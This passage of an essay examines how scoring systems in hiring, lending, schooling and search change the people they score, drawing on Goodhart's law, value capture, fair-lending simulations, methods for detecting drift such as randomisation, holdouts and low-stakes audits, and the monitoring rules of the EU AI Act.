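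A widening gap doesn't prove that the score caused it. Perhaps the local college closed and performance would have fallen to 55 without the score, in which case the system did some good. The gap in averages is also weak evidence of whether the employer picks the right people. If the same coaching added 12 points to every applicant's score, their order would stay the same, and the main loss would be what they paid for the coaching.

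### Four versions of Goodhart's law

A score is a proxy for its goal, and it often drifts from that goal because people use it to make decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

The regressional version affects every imperfect measure. If a score *M* equals true quality *G* plus random noise, then choosing people with a high *M* also favours people whose noise happened to raise their score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, an applicant who scores 20 points above average is typically only 10 points better than average. An employer can allow for this by discounting high scores. The discrepancy exists from the first day and grows only if the employer becomes choosier or the score gets noisier. It therefore can't by itself explain a gap that widens under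 a constant cut-off.

In the extremal version, a pattern that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Past applicants whose CVs matched 70% of the advertised skills may have had more relevant experience than those whose CVs matched 40%. But an applicant whose CV matches 100% may have copied the advertisement. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the old data contain few such cases.

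The causal version occurs when the scorer intervenes and breaks the link that made the measure useful. Suppose results on two school tests are correlated, and a teacher then trains pupils in test-taking. Their marks may rise on both tests, but one result will probably predict the other less well. Credit-builder loans can fail in a similar way. A record of regular payments is usually a good sign, but an extra loan can make someone who already has several fall behind.

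In the adversarial version, other people with their own aims cause the score to drift from its goal, as when law schools moved students with low test scores into night programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant also cite the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the payment.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose ten applicants in a thousand have invented their entire careers and score 100, while no honest applicant scores above 95. With a pass mark of 80, an employer might admit 100 honest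 applicants and the ten frauds, which is a decent pool. If the employer raised the pass mark to 96 because of a few bad hires, it would admit only the frauds.

### When the proxy pays the scorer

Sometimes a proxy closely tracks what the scorer wants, but what the scorer wants differs from its stated goal. Better data will not fix this mismatch.

The American bank Wells Fargo said that it wanted long-term relationships with its customers, and it judged branch staff by how many products they sold to each one. Staff opened accounts, possibly millions of them, without customers' permission. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) rightly mentions the bank as a case in which metrics replaced strategy. The number of products was a poor measure of good relationships, but the bank also expected to make money by selling more products, which gave managers a reason not to examine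 a rising figure too closely.

Online platforms have a similar conflict of interest. A recommender system scores videos and articles, and those scores affect how many people see a publisher's work. A platform may say that it wants to show people things they value, but *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* describes a business in which such systems capture users' attention, collect data about them and deliver advertisements. Clicks are a reasonable measure of success in that business but a poor measure of the value of an investigative article that took months to research and may matter for years. A publisher that depends on clicks therefore has less reason to pay for another. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count it as steering when a platform pushes consumption towards a pattern that suits its own objectives.

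### Credit scores outside lending

A score can also drift because someone finds a second use for it. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label" use, by analogy with prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat. Credit records are the standard example, since lenders use them but American employers and insurers do too.

In hiring, a credit record may not predict what the employer cares about, as Dobbie and colleagues found with old bankruptcies. In car insurance, credit scores do help predict claims, but the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the political debate over their use and found that many policymakers were not satisfied with a correlation. They wanted to know why people with poor credit made more claims, and they were especially reluctant to let insurers charge more to people whose credit had suffered because of illness or divorce. Whether a second use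 is legitimate therefore depends on more than accuracy.

A second use of the data also affects the original one. If a poor credit record leaves someone without a job, as the Swedish default flag did, and that person then misses payments, the lender's score looks more accurate even though the formula hasn't changed. The lender may not know that employers use the data.

School grades went through a similar change. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on a history of American grading by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt. Early grades had low stakes, differed from school to school and existed mainly to encourage pupils. Administrators and employers then wanted something they could read quickly and compare across schools, and standard grades suited them better than teachers' written comments. The comments were more useful to pupils, because a teacher could give a future nurse different advice from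 a future journalist.

### A fair-lending rule that can lower credit scores

Scoring can also drift from its goal when a rule meant to help people ends up harming them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied lending rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. One rule, demographic parity, requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group. Another, equality of opportunity, requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

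Their model follows what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. In the simulations, repayment raises the score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability *ρ*, the expected change is

Δ = 75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*),

which is positive only if *ρ* is above two-thirds. The bank is more cautious, because a default costs it much more than a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times as much, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but a bank that maximises profit refuses them. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend a little more therefore helps the group. A rule that pushes lending far below two-thirds can hurt it.

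Suppose a small group has 100 applicants. Twenty each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, thirty have a 50% chance, and the rest are less likely to repay. Without a required lending rate, the bank lends only to the first twenty, whose scores rise by an average of 52.5 points each. That raises the whole group's average by 10.5 points. If the bank must match a 50% lending rate in the larger group, it also lends to the next thirty, whose scores fall by an average of 37.5 points each. The group's average then falls by 0.75 points, even though the proxy, equal lending rates, is fully met.

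The bank looks for the most profitable lending rate to apply to both groups, so if the disadvantaged group is small, that rate stays close to what suits the larger group.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the 301,536 credit scores that Milli and colleagues used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score, but equality of opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule did harm, because the bank had been so strict that it had plenty of room to lend more. A rule that increases lending to a group is also more likely to help if the bank has underestimated the group's ability to repay and so lent it too little.

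These simulations used real credit scores, but the gains and losses of points were assumptions. The model also predicts only one step ahead and assumes that a refused applicant is no worse off than before. It includes only credit scores and leaves out what borrowers did with the money.

Longer horizons can reverse the result. In the simulations in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity hurt the advantaged group for a time but eventually left both groups better off. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) worked out when a fairer policy can end up better for the lender as well. For rules that aim to help the worst-off group, this depends on the disadvantaged borrowers on whom the lender would just break even. If lending to them leaves them in a state that costs the lender less in future than refusing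 them would, giving too little weight to fairness leaves both sides worse off. Rules that equalise the groups may reduce lending to the advantaged group, so the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged one.

In all of these papers, the outcome depends on how a loan affects the people who only just qualify for it, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A regulator that doesn't know this effect can't tell whether equal lending rates will help. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming at the outcome directly, by having the bank give up a limited amount of profit to raise the group's average score as far as possible. The bank would then make more loans than it would otherwise choose to, but none to people whom a loan would probably hurt. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that if the bank measures success by accuracy, its results can improve because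 borrowers have become less likely to repay.

### When people adopt the score as their own goal

In all these cases the stated goal does not change, so somebody can still compare it with the score. The comparison becomes much harder if people start to want the score for its own sake. Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, calls this value capture. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and an institution or device presents them with a simplified version, usually as a number. They then base their decisions on the simplified version without adjusting it to their own circumstances. For example, two friends of a relative of Nguyen's refused to go to the opera on a European holiday because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

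A person can use a metric without being captured by it. A student who wants to reform immigration law may have good reason to care about a school's rank, since a prestigious degree brings influence. That student is still using the ranking as a tool if they would accept a lower-ranked school for better training in activism. Nguyen thinks the law school rankings captured many applicants, who came to assume that the best school was the highest-ranked one. Capture may not be needed to explain the deans' behaviour, because a dean can chase a ranking under pressure while still thinking it worthless.

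Capture can happen without a reward. The United Nations publishes a ranking of countries by quality of life, the Human Development Index, with a long report explaining that the ranking is a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, though no money or power depended on it. Captured people also don't always know that their values have changed. An academic may sincerely say that understanding is what matters but judge every article by how often others cite it, so a survey of the academic's values wouldn't reveal the change.

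An institution's aims can change through staff turnover, even if no one in it changes their mind. In the interview by Ossandón and colleagues, Michael Sauder recalled that some deans in the law school study remembered the profession before rankings. Newer deans take the job knowing that rankings come with it, and Sauder suspected that they question rankings less, though he called this an empirical question. He had already seen people who were good at managing the numbers take over associate dean posts.

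Value capture can therefore mislead anyone who tracks the gap. Suppose the managers in the invented example have read applicants' scores for five years and have come to think of a good employee as someone who scores well. They start to rate performance accordingly, so the performance figure rises from 61 to 70 and the gap shrinks from 11 points to 2, although nobody is doing the job any better.

Nguyen's objection to capture is mainly practical. People do better with values that they have adjusted to their own lives, and an institution's metric can't be adjusted this way because it has to be the same for everyone to be useful. English landholders once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. Hides were sensible for sharing out land fairly, but their size varied with the soil and the weather, and only local people could judge it. Acres are a fixed size, so a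 distant official could administer them. Nguyen also gives a personal example from rock climbing. Trying to move up the standard difficulty scale made him miserable, and he began to enjoy the sport only when he looked for elegant climbs.

C. Thi Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, opens with how rankings captured his own values. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he absorbed the philosophy profession's journal rankings so thoroughly that he became bored and nearly left the profession. The book also bears on AI, because models learn from data that institutions chose to collect. University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score' Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts student success. If it optimises for graduation, it ignores whether students became more curious. A university that relied on such software could gradually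 come to define success as graduation.

Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy describe the same tendency across a whole society in *The Ordinal Society* (2024). They argue that constant measurement and ranking create new kinds of competition and moral judgment, so that people hesitate to ride with an unrated driver or let a flat to a tenant without a risk score. Old advantages can then look like merit. Someone from a family that could always cover an unexpected bill has a spotless payment record, and everyone, including that person, can easily mistake the record for a sign of good character. If Fourcade and Healy are right, people with low scores may not complain about drift, because they think their scores are correct.

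### The case for letting a score change people

People often want a metric to change them. Many buy a fitness tracker because they know they won't exercise otherwise, and Nguyen accepts that this works. Clear numbers can also settle arguments. Henderson, in *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, points out that two people counting the adults in a room may disagree about who is an adult, but will get the same answer if the rule is that adulthood starts at 18. A surgeon's long-held aim "to do good work" may be too vague to fail at, so the surgeon may learn a lot from a figure that compares actual deaths with expected ones.

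People may also sincerely endorse the change. Someone who took up walking for the step count may come to love walking, which hardly seems a loss. But endorsement is weaker evidence when it comes after the change, because the metric may have produced the values people now use to judge it. It counts for more if they could still give the metric up. Under Nguyen's test, someone is in control of a metric if they sometimes step back, ask whether it serves their larger purpose, and drop it if it doesn't. A person with a fitness tracker can easily do this, but a courier whose work depends on a rating has to keep pursuing it even after they stop believing in it.

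### Who decides that the goal has moved

A change in the scored population counts as a success if the independent measure of the stated goal improves more than it would have without the score, and if the improvement does not harm people outside the measure. Monitored drivers had fewer accidents, so the monitoring scheme succeeded while it lasted. Falling death rates among surgical patients in New York did not by themselves show success, because surgeons could also lower the rates by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

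Goals should sometimes change. An employer may discover that applicants' new skills are useful for work it hadn't thought of. But a scorer can use the same argument to excuse drift. If the employer in the example announces that it had wanted polished applicants all along, its 11-point gap disappears. A real change of goal is a decision that someone makes openly, for reasons that would have made sense before the scores moved. The employer can also keep reporting the old measure for a few years so that others can judge what it gave up.

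Who may make that decision depends on whose goal it is. A lender can choose how much risk to take with its own money, but it has no special authority to declare that its borrowers are better off. A benefits agency gets its purpose from legislation, so neither its managers nor its vendor should be able to replace that purpose with whatever the model predicts well. In practice, vendors often make such substitutions. A company that trains a hiring model on interview invitations has defined a good candidate as one whom recruiters invite, and the employer that buys the model may never have considered what "a good candidate" should mean.

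One remedy is to ask everyone affected. Many philosophers now hold that a measure is legitimate if its value judgments match those of its stakeholders. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge replies that they have not shown that successful measurement leaves enough freedom to match stakeholders' values. If only one or two ways of measuring something work, stakeholders have little choice.

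Letting people choose their own targets also doesn't remove the pressure to simplify. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how humanities staff at his university agreed to ask the administration for 5% more posts and a long-term increase in the share of staff of colour. He would have liked to add creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but nobody could think of a way to track these over the years, so the targets left out much of what the staff cared about.

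Nguyen's answer is "value federalism", which means setting some values for everyone and leaving others to smaller groups or individuals. Vaccination rates and carbon emissions need a common target because the results depend on everyone pursuing the same thing. Schools may not need a common definition of a good teacher or counsellor. A school district could agree on one way to record absences and let each school say what it looks for when hiring. The district would then have no single score for comparing all its teachers, and many administrators buy scores precisely to make that comparison.

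## Measurements that could reveal the drift

Scorers typically check a model's accuracy, calibration and selection rates for different groups. A drifting score can pass all three checks because each relies on data that the score has helped to produce. The lender's predictions that settled at 20% were perfectly calibrated, even though its own pricing had caused half the defaults.

A one-off bias audit can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer, and its model passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. An auditor would notice that women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men. If women hear about this and most stop applying, the employer may later pass 50 of 100 men and 20 of 40 women. An audit would then find equal pass rates, even though the number of women who pass has fallen from 30 to 20.

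To detect drift, a scorer needs evidence unaffected by its score, such as the outcomes of people whose treatment it chose at random or the results of a test that nobody has a reason to game.

### Randomising some decisions

People with high and low scores also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the score. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) therefore assign each person one of two predictions at random instead of using a model. The organisation acts on the predictions as usual, and a standard statistical test compares the two groups' outcomes. Any difference beyond chance must come from the predictions. An organisation can run this test while it collects its first training data, before it has a model.

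A lender that already has a model can randomise much less, as long as it records every prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that random variation in predictions reveals a new model's effects if the old system had some chance of making the same predictions for the same kind of person. For example, a lender might randomly shift each predicted risk by up to 2 percentage points before setting the interest rate. It could then work out how borrowers would fare under any model within 2 points of the current one. It would need further assumptions to predict how they would fare under a model that rates them 10 points safer.

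Cut-offs provide similar evidence without an experiment, as the 14-day rule for credit inquiries did, but only about people close to the cut-off. A bank that learns how a higher rate affects borrowers just below its cut-off would still have to assume that the effect is the same for those far below it.

What to randomise depends on how the score affects people. If a credit score affects borrowers only through the interest rate, randomising the rate is enough. A dropout warning may affect students partly by lowering their teachers' expectations, so a school would have to randomise whether teachers see the warning.

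These experiments can miss gaming altogether. Applicants in both groups have read the same advice about what the model rewards, so comparing them doesn't reveal how the advice has changed them. An employer could introduce the score in some cities a few years before others, but this would require many cities and a long wait. It could also change the scoring rule slightly for everyone and watch how applications change. Gao and colleagues use small changes of this kind to estimate how sensitive a population is to a model.

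### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its higher interest rate causes defaults. It charges one random group the standard rate and an equally large group the higher rate. If *a* and *b* are the shares who default in each group, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula for the number of borrowers needed in each is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

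The 3.84 is the value the test statistic must exceed for a result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 12% default at the standard rate and 20% at the higher one, the top of the fraction is 0.64 − 0.1024 = 0.5376 and the bottom is 2 × 0.0064 = 0.0128. Their ratio is 42, so *N* is about 161.

With 161 borrowers in each group, the expected result lies exactly on the threshold, so the lender would miss a real effect about half the time. The lender would need roughly twice as many borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

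| Default at standard rate | Default at higher rate | Borrowers per group, by the formula | Borrowers per group, for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | 161 | 330 |
| 20% | 23.2% | 1,270 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 21% | 12,500 | 25,600 |

The second row uses the 3.2-point effect that Duarte and Fonseca found for one extra counted inquiry. A lender can reduce the number of people it treats differently by comparing a small random group with all its other borrowers. The small group then needs only about half as many people, or roughly 1,300 in the second row. For a lender with 50,000 borrowers at the higher rate, that is 2.6% of them.

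Even with an equal split, a lender with only 2,000 such borrowers could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. Gower-Winter and Krempl use "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where the sample is too small to detect the effect. Even if a small lender finds no effect, its score may still be causing defaults.

The formula also assumes that everyone responds alike. If the higher rate raises default by 3.2 points in a third of borrowers and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is about 1.1 points, and the trial needs about nine times as many people. A lender that suspects harm to people with negative entries on their credit reports should therefore test that group separately.

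### People without a score

Another approach is to leave some people unscored. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If a hospital later retrains the score on all its patients, the data will include women with high scores who did fairly well because many of them took aspirin. Similar women may then get low scores, and they may not be given the drug.

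A holdout set prevents this. The hospital chooses some women at random, calculates no score for them and gives them the best care available without one. It then trains the next model only on these women. Training on women who had a score but no aspirin would not work, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

Without a holdout, retraining can also settle on a score that looks accurate but leads to too little treatment. In another of their examples, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score can settle at 30%, because doctors then give a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%.

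A larger holdout makes the next model more accurate for everyone but leaves more people without the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout grows no faster than *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the size of the population. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean about four times the total cost, or half as much per patient.

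One objection to a holdout is that the women in it get worse care for the sake of data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this looks "ethically tenuous" but reply that a holdout confines the harm to a few people, whereas a wrongly updated score affects everybody. Their argument is good when a medical score helps patients, but weaker in lending and hiring, where the scorer gains from accuracy and the person scored may not.

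In those settings, the scorer can randomise only in people's favour, for instance by interviewing a random 2% of the job applicants its model rejected. The employer then bears most of the burden. Randomly rejecting strong applicants would also produce data but would be much harder to justify. Since a loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it, a lender could limit the trial to applicants who narrowly missed its cut-off and agree to absorb some of the losses.

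A permanent holdout also allows the calibration check that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, because it shows what happens to people without the score. But it removes only one scorer's influence. A borrower in one bank's holdout still has a credit score at every other bank, and has probably already paid more because of it.

### A test with no stakes

The best-known precedent for checking a score against a low-stakes measure comes from Texas schools in the 1990s. Pupils had to pass the state's test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and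 has no consequences for them.

Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores puts both tests on one scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on pupils' race or ethnicity, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. A gain of 0.15 would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the earlier group, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th.

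The tests also gave different results on inequality. The gap between white and black pupils shrank on the TAAS and grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half as large. An official who looked only at the state's test would have concluded that schools were becoming more equal.

Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than the national gain, though their TAAS scores rose even more. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another team at RAND, the research organisation that published the study, had celebrated Texas's NAEP results in the same year. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because the other team compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared progress on two tests within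 Texas.

Klein and colleagues did not establish why the results differed. Coaching is a plausible explanation, because the state published each year's questions and the next year's looked very similar. The tests may also have covered somewhat different skills.

Correlations can show whether a score still ranks people or organisations correctly, which a comparison of average gains can't. Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three tests besides the TAAS, the state's own test. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, but a school's average on the TAAS was almost unrelated to its average on them (−0.07 to 0.21). The schools were not a representative sample, so the result may not apply to the whole state.

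An employer could do something similar by giving a short work sample to 200 randomly chosen applicants each year, including some with low scores. It would promise that the result could not affect their applications. The markers would not see the scores, in case managers have come to think of a good employee as someone who scores well. The employer could then check whether the work samples improve as fast as the scores and whether high scorers still do better. Some applicants won't try hard on a test that doesn't count, but this affects comparisons over time only if their effort changes. The employer could also pay applicants to encourage them to try.

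People can game audit measures too. Even NAEP may have overstated the gains in Texas, because the state excluded more pupils with disabilities over time and held more pupils back. But NAEP's design gives schools little to gain from coaching. Outsiders choose the schools, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and nobody gets a score for a pupil, school or district. An employer can copy these features and publish the share of invited people who did not take part. If the employer starts basing managers' pay on the work samples, it will need a new audit.

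### Following people across employers

An employer that examines only its own records can't tell whether the people it rejects find work elsewhere. A vendor's records let Bommasani and colleagues follow applicants from one of its clients to another. Researchers who send out made-up applications can also compare employers, but they can't see how the employers reach their decisions. Testing a vendor's model in isolation doesn't show what happened to real applicants.

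To repeat the study, an auditor would need a lasting identifier for each person and a record of every position they applied for and every decision. The auditor could then compare the share of people rejected everywhere with the share expected if the decisions were independent, and compare groups' selection rates for each position separately. Counting applicants from each group every year would also reveal a fall in applications like the one hidden by equal pass rates in the example of men and women.

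Testing each position separately gives little information when there are few applicants. If an employer accepts 9 of 15 white applicants and 6 of 15 black applicants, the ratio of their acceptance rates is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 of 1,746 positions in their analysis of black applicants. An auditor can combine several years of data for the same position, but this delays the warning. The records also can't show whether the rejected people would have done the job well, so the auditor needs work samples or trial hires too.

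### Average and spread

Applicants can become more alike without any change in the average. Suppose half of a charity's applicants rate themselves 3 out of 10 for analytical thinking and the other half rate themselves 7. A few years later, everyone has learned to answer 5. The average is still 5, but the standard deviation has fallen from 2 to 0, and the charity can no longer use the answers to tell applicants apart.

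A scorer can track this drift by storing applications in their original form and calculating the standard deviation of each feature every year. For free text, it could use a language model to turn a random sample of applications into lists of numbers, then measure the average distance between pairs. It should use the same model for old and new texts, because the effects of switching models could be mistaken for changes in the applicants.

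*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that rewards creators for consistency because a consistent channel's popularity is easier to predict. The platform's predictions would become more accurate as the videos became more alike, so the loss of variety could look like technical progress.

The spread among applicants can shrink for reasons other than the score. Applicants everywhere may be using the same chatbot, for example, so the scorer should compare its own applicants with people who apply to employers that don't use the score. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, for separating shifts that a model caused from shifts with outside causes. Even when the score does cause people to become more alike, the change may be an improvement, as when every surgeon adopts a safer technique.

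### Performative power

A regulator may want to know how much a scorer could change people if it chose to, as well as what its current score does. Performative power measures this. In Hardt and colleagues' definition, it is

P = sup over *f* of (1/*n*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*; *f*))].

*z*(*u*) is the data on person *u* as things stand, and *z*(*u*; *f*) is what the data would be if the scorer took action *f*, such as adopting a new model. The function "dist" measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and the sum divided by *n* averages over the *n* people scored. "Sup" means the largest value any available action could produce (strictly, the least upper bound), so an experiment that tests a single action gives a lower bound on P.

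Hardt and colleagues proved that a scorer with little performative power can gain little from steering the people it scores. If it simply trains on existing data, its error is at most 4*LP* above the lowest achievable, where *P* is its performative power and *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A regulator that finds high performative power has shown only that steering might be worthwhile, not that the scorer is doing it.

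The earlier example of an employer and cosmetic points shows how personalisation increases performative power. Each applicant will add up to 20 points to get a job worth 10. Suppose their honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 80. Compared with having no score, a single cut-off of 60 affects only applicants whose honest scores are between 40 and 60. They make up a quarter of the pool and add 10 points on average, so the average change across all applicants is 2.5 points. If the employer could instead set a personal cut-off 20 points above each applicant's honest score, everyone would add 20. Hardt and colleagues proved that full personalisation maximises performative power in their model of a monopoly.

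The drift is smaller when applicants have other job options. If every applicant can get another job worth 6, this one, worth 10, is worth only 4 more to them, and nobody will add more than 8 points to their score.

Competition can reduce a firm's performative power, its ability to change people's behaviour on its own, to zero. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer the same service, use a single cut-off each and avoid models that lose money. Each firm undercuts the other until neither can lower its cut-off without a loss. If one then raises its cut-off, people simply go to the other, so neither can change anyone's behaviour alone. Zero performative power doesn't mean that scoring has left people unchanged, because they may still be spending money to reach the cut-off that both firms use. The result also doesn't hold if firms act together, because their power then adds up. Employers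 that all use one vendor's model may come close to acting together without any agreement between them.

### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a results page. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect without Google's cooperation.

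The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter, which recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months. For each search, it randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. Changing the page took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. They discarded each participant's first four days of data in case awareness of the study had changed their behaviour.

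On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second result. When it moved down two places, its share of clicks fell by 27 percentage points, which is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, a lower place combined with advertisements and boxes cut the top result's clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain because those searches produced only 3.2% of the clicks.

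The result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that used clicks to check its ranking would therefore have found support for every order the researchers tried, much as a lender does at a stable point. Google's own order still seemed somewhat better, because its usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there.

The participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The experiment also measured immediate clicks and left out changes website owners make to rank higher. To suggest what such figures could mean for a business, the researchers imagined a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors through Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving when the site is among the top two results. In that case, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

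### Access for independent auditors

Powermeter worked because search results pass through the user's browser. An applicant's hiring score usually goes straight to the employer, so an extension in the applicant's browser can't change or record it.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles for outside researchers on social media: they can't change the system, can't see its data and don't know how it works. Platforms run large experiments but seldom disclose them, and they give access to only a few chosen academics. The paper recommends open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own recommendation feeds. Hiring and credit scores have no obvious equivalent, so independent auditors in those fields need the scorer's cooperation or a legal right to the data.

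Vendors' concerns about trade secrets and private information in their records don't rule out an audit. Powermeter never stored what people searched for, and an auditor could work on a vendor's own computers and publish only rates and averages. In the pymetrics study, the researchers kept their independence under an agreement that protected confidential company information. Their access ended in December 2025, but drift may take years to appear. An employer could write continuing auditor access into its contract before it buys a score, when the vendor has the most reason to agree.

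### Matching methods to forms of drift

| Form of drift | Method that can catch it | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A low score causes the outcome it predicts | Randomised decisions, or a comparison of people on either side of a cut-off | Small effects, and people far from the cut-off |
| Retraining preserves mistakes about people the scorer refuses | Random acceptance of some refused applicants | Harm from other organisations' scores |
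| Retraining mistakes the effect of help for low risk | A holdout of people without a score | Effects the score has on people in the holdout, for instance through advice they have read |
| Scores rise but the quality they should measure does not | A low-stakes test of a random sample, repeated over several years | Qualities the test leaves out |
| Managers come to judge performance by the score | Work samples marked by people who can't see the scores | Markers who already share the score's standards |
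| Every employer rejects the same people | Records that follow applicants across employers | Whether the rejected people could do the job |
| Pooled figures hide a disparity, or a group stops applying | Selection rates for each position, with yearly counts of applicants | Disparities in positions with few applicants |
| Applicants become more alike | The spread of each feature, compared with a group that nobody scored | Whether the change is an improvement |
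| A scorer steers people to suit itself | Experiments that measure performative power, together with a low-stakes measure of the stated goal | Actions that nobody tested, and slow changes |

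## What current law requires scorers to watch

Nearly all the law on scoring protects individuals, or requires comparisons between groups, at the moment of decision. As a result, an employer may have to compare its pass rates for men and women every year without having to check whether most of the women have stopped applying. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its rules for hiring and credit scores won't apply until 2 December 2027.

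### Feedback loops and monitoring in the AI Act

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that filters job applications, evaluates workers, grades students or assesses a person's creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses the score.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Providers must design them to remove or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. A clear case is a hiring model that updates itself on the choices of recruiters who have already seen its scores.

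It is harder to say whether Article 15 covers the lender whose predictions settled at 20%. If the lender fits a new version by hand once a year, its system may not count as one that keeps learning. Its predictions are also perfectly calibrated, so it could argue that they aren't biased. A broad reading would cover this lender, and also any hiring score that leads applicants to change what they write, since what they write is the system's next input. Courts won't settle the question for some years.

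Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Of these laws, it comes closest to requiring the repeated measurements that reveal drift. But the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy. In the case of the employer whose applicants' scores rose by 12 points while job performance rose by one, the vendor could appear to comply by reporting that the score still predicts recruiters' ratings. A strict regulator could reply that the vendor sold the score as a way to find good workers, so accuracy should mean how well the score identifies them. The Act gives this reply some support because it requires providers to take a system's intended purpose into account.

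The European Commission could settle the matter when it explains what a monitoring plan should contain. It was originally going to set a binding template, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that template to ask for an outcome that the score could not have influenced. This would be an easy improvement, though vendors could ignore it.

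Vendors also usually lack data on how recruits turned out, which the employer has. The Act lets vendors use data from their customers, but customers need to keep a system's automatic logs for only six months, which is too short to show a change over five years. A bank must assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers have no such duty for a hiring score.

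### The delay

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Euronews (2025) listed software that analyses CVs or assesses loan applications among the systems affected. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, cites late technical standards and a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. For the scores discussed here, though, the effect is close to a pause, because the regulation postpones the requirements monitored under Article 72, though not Article 72 itself.

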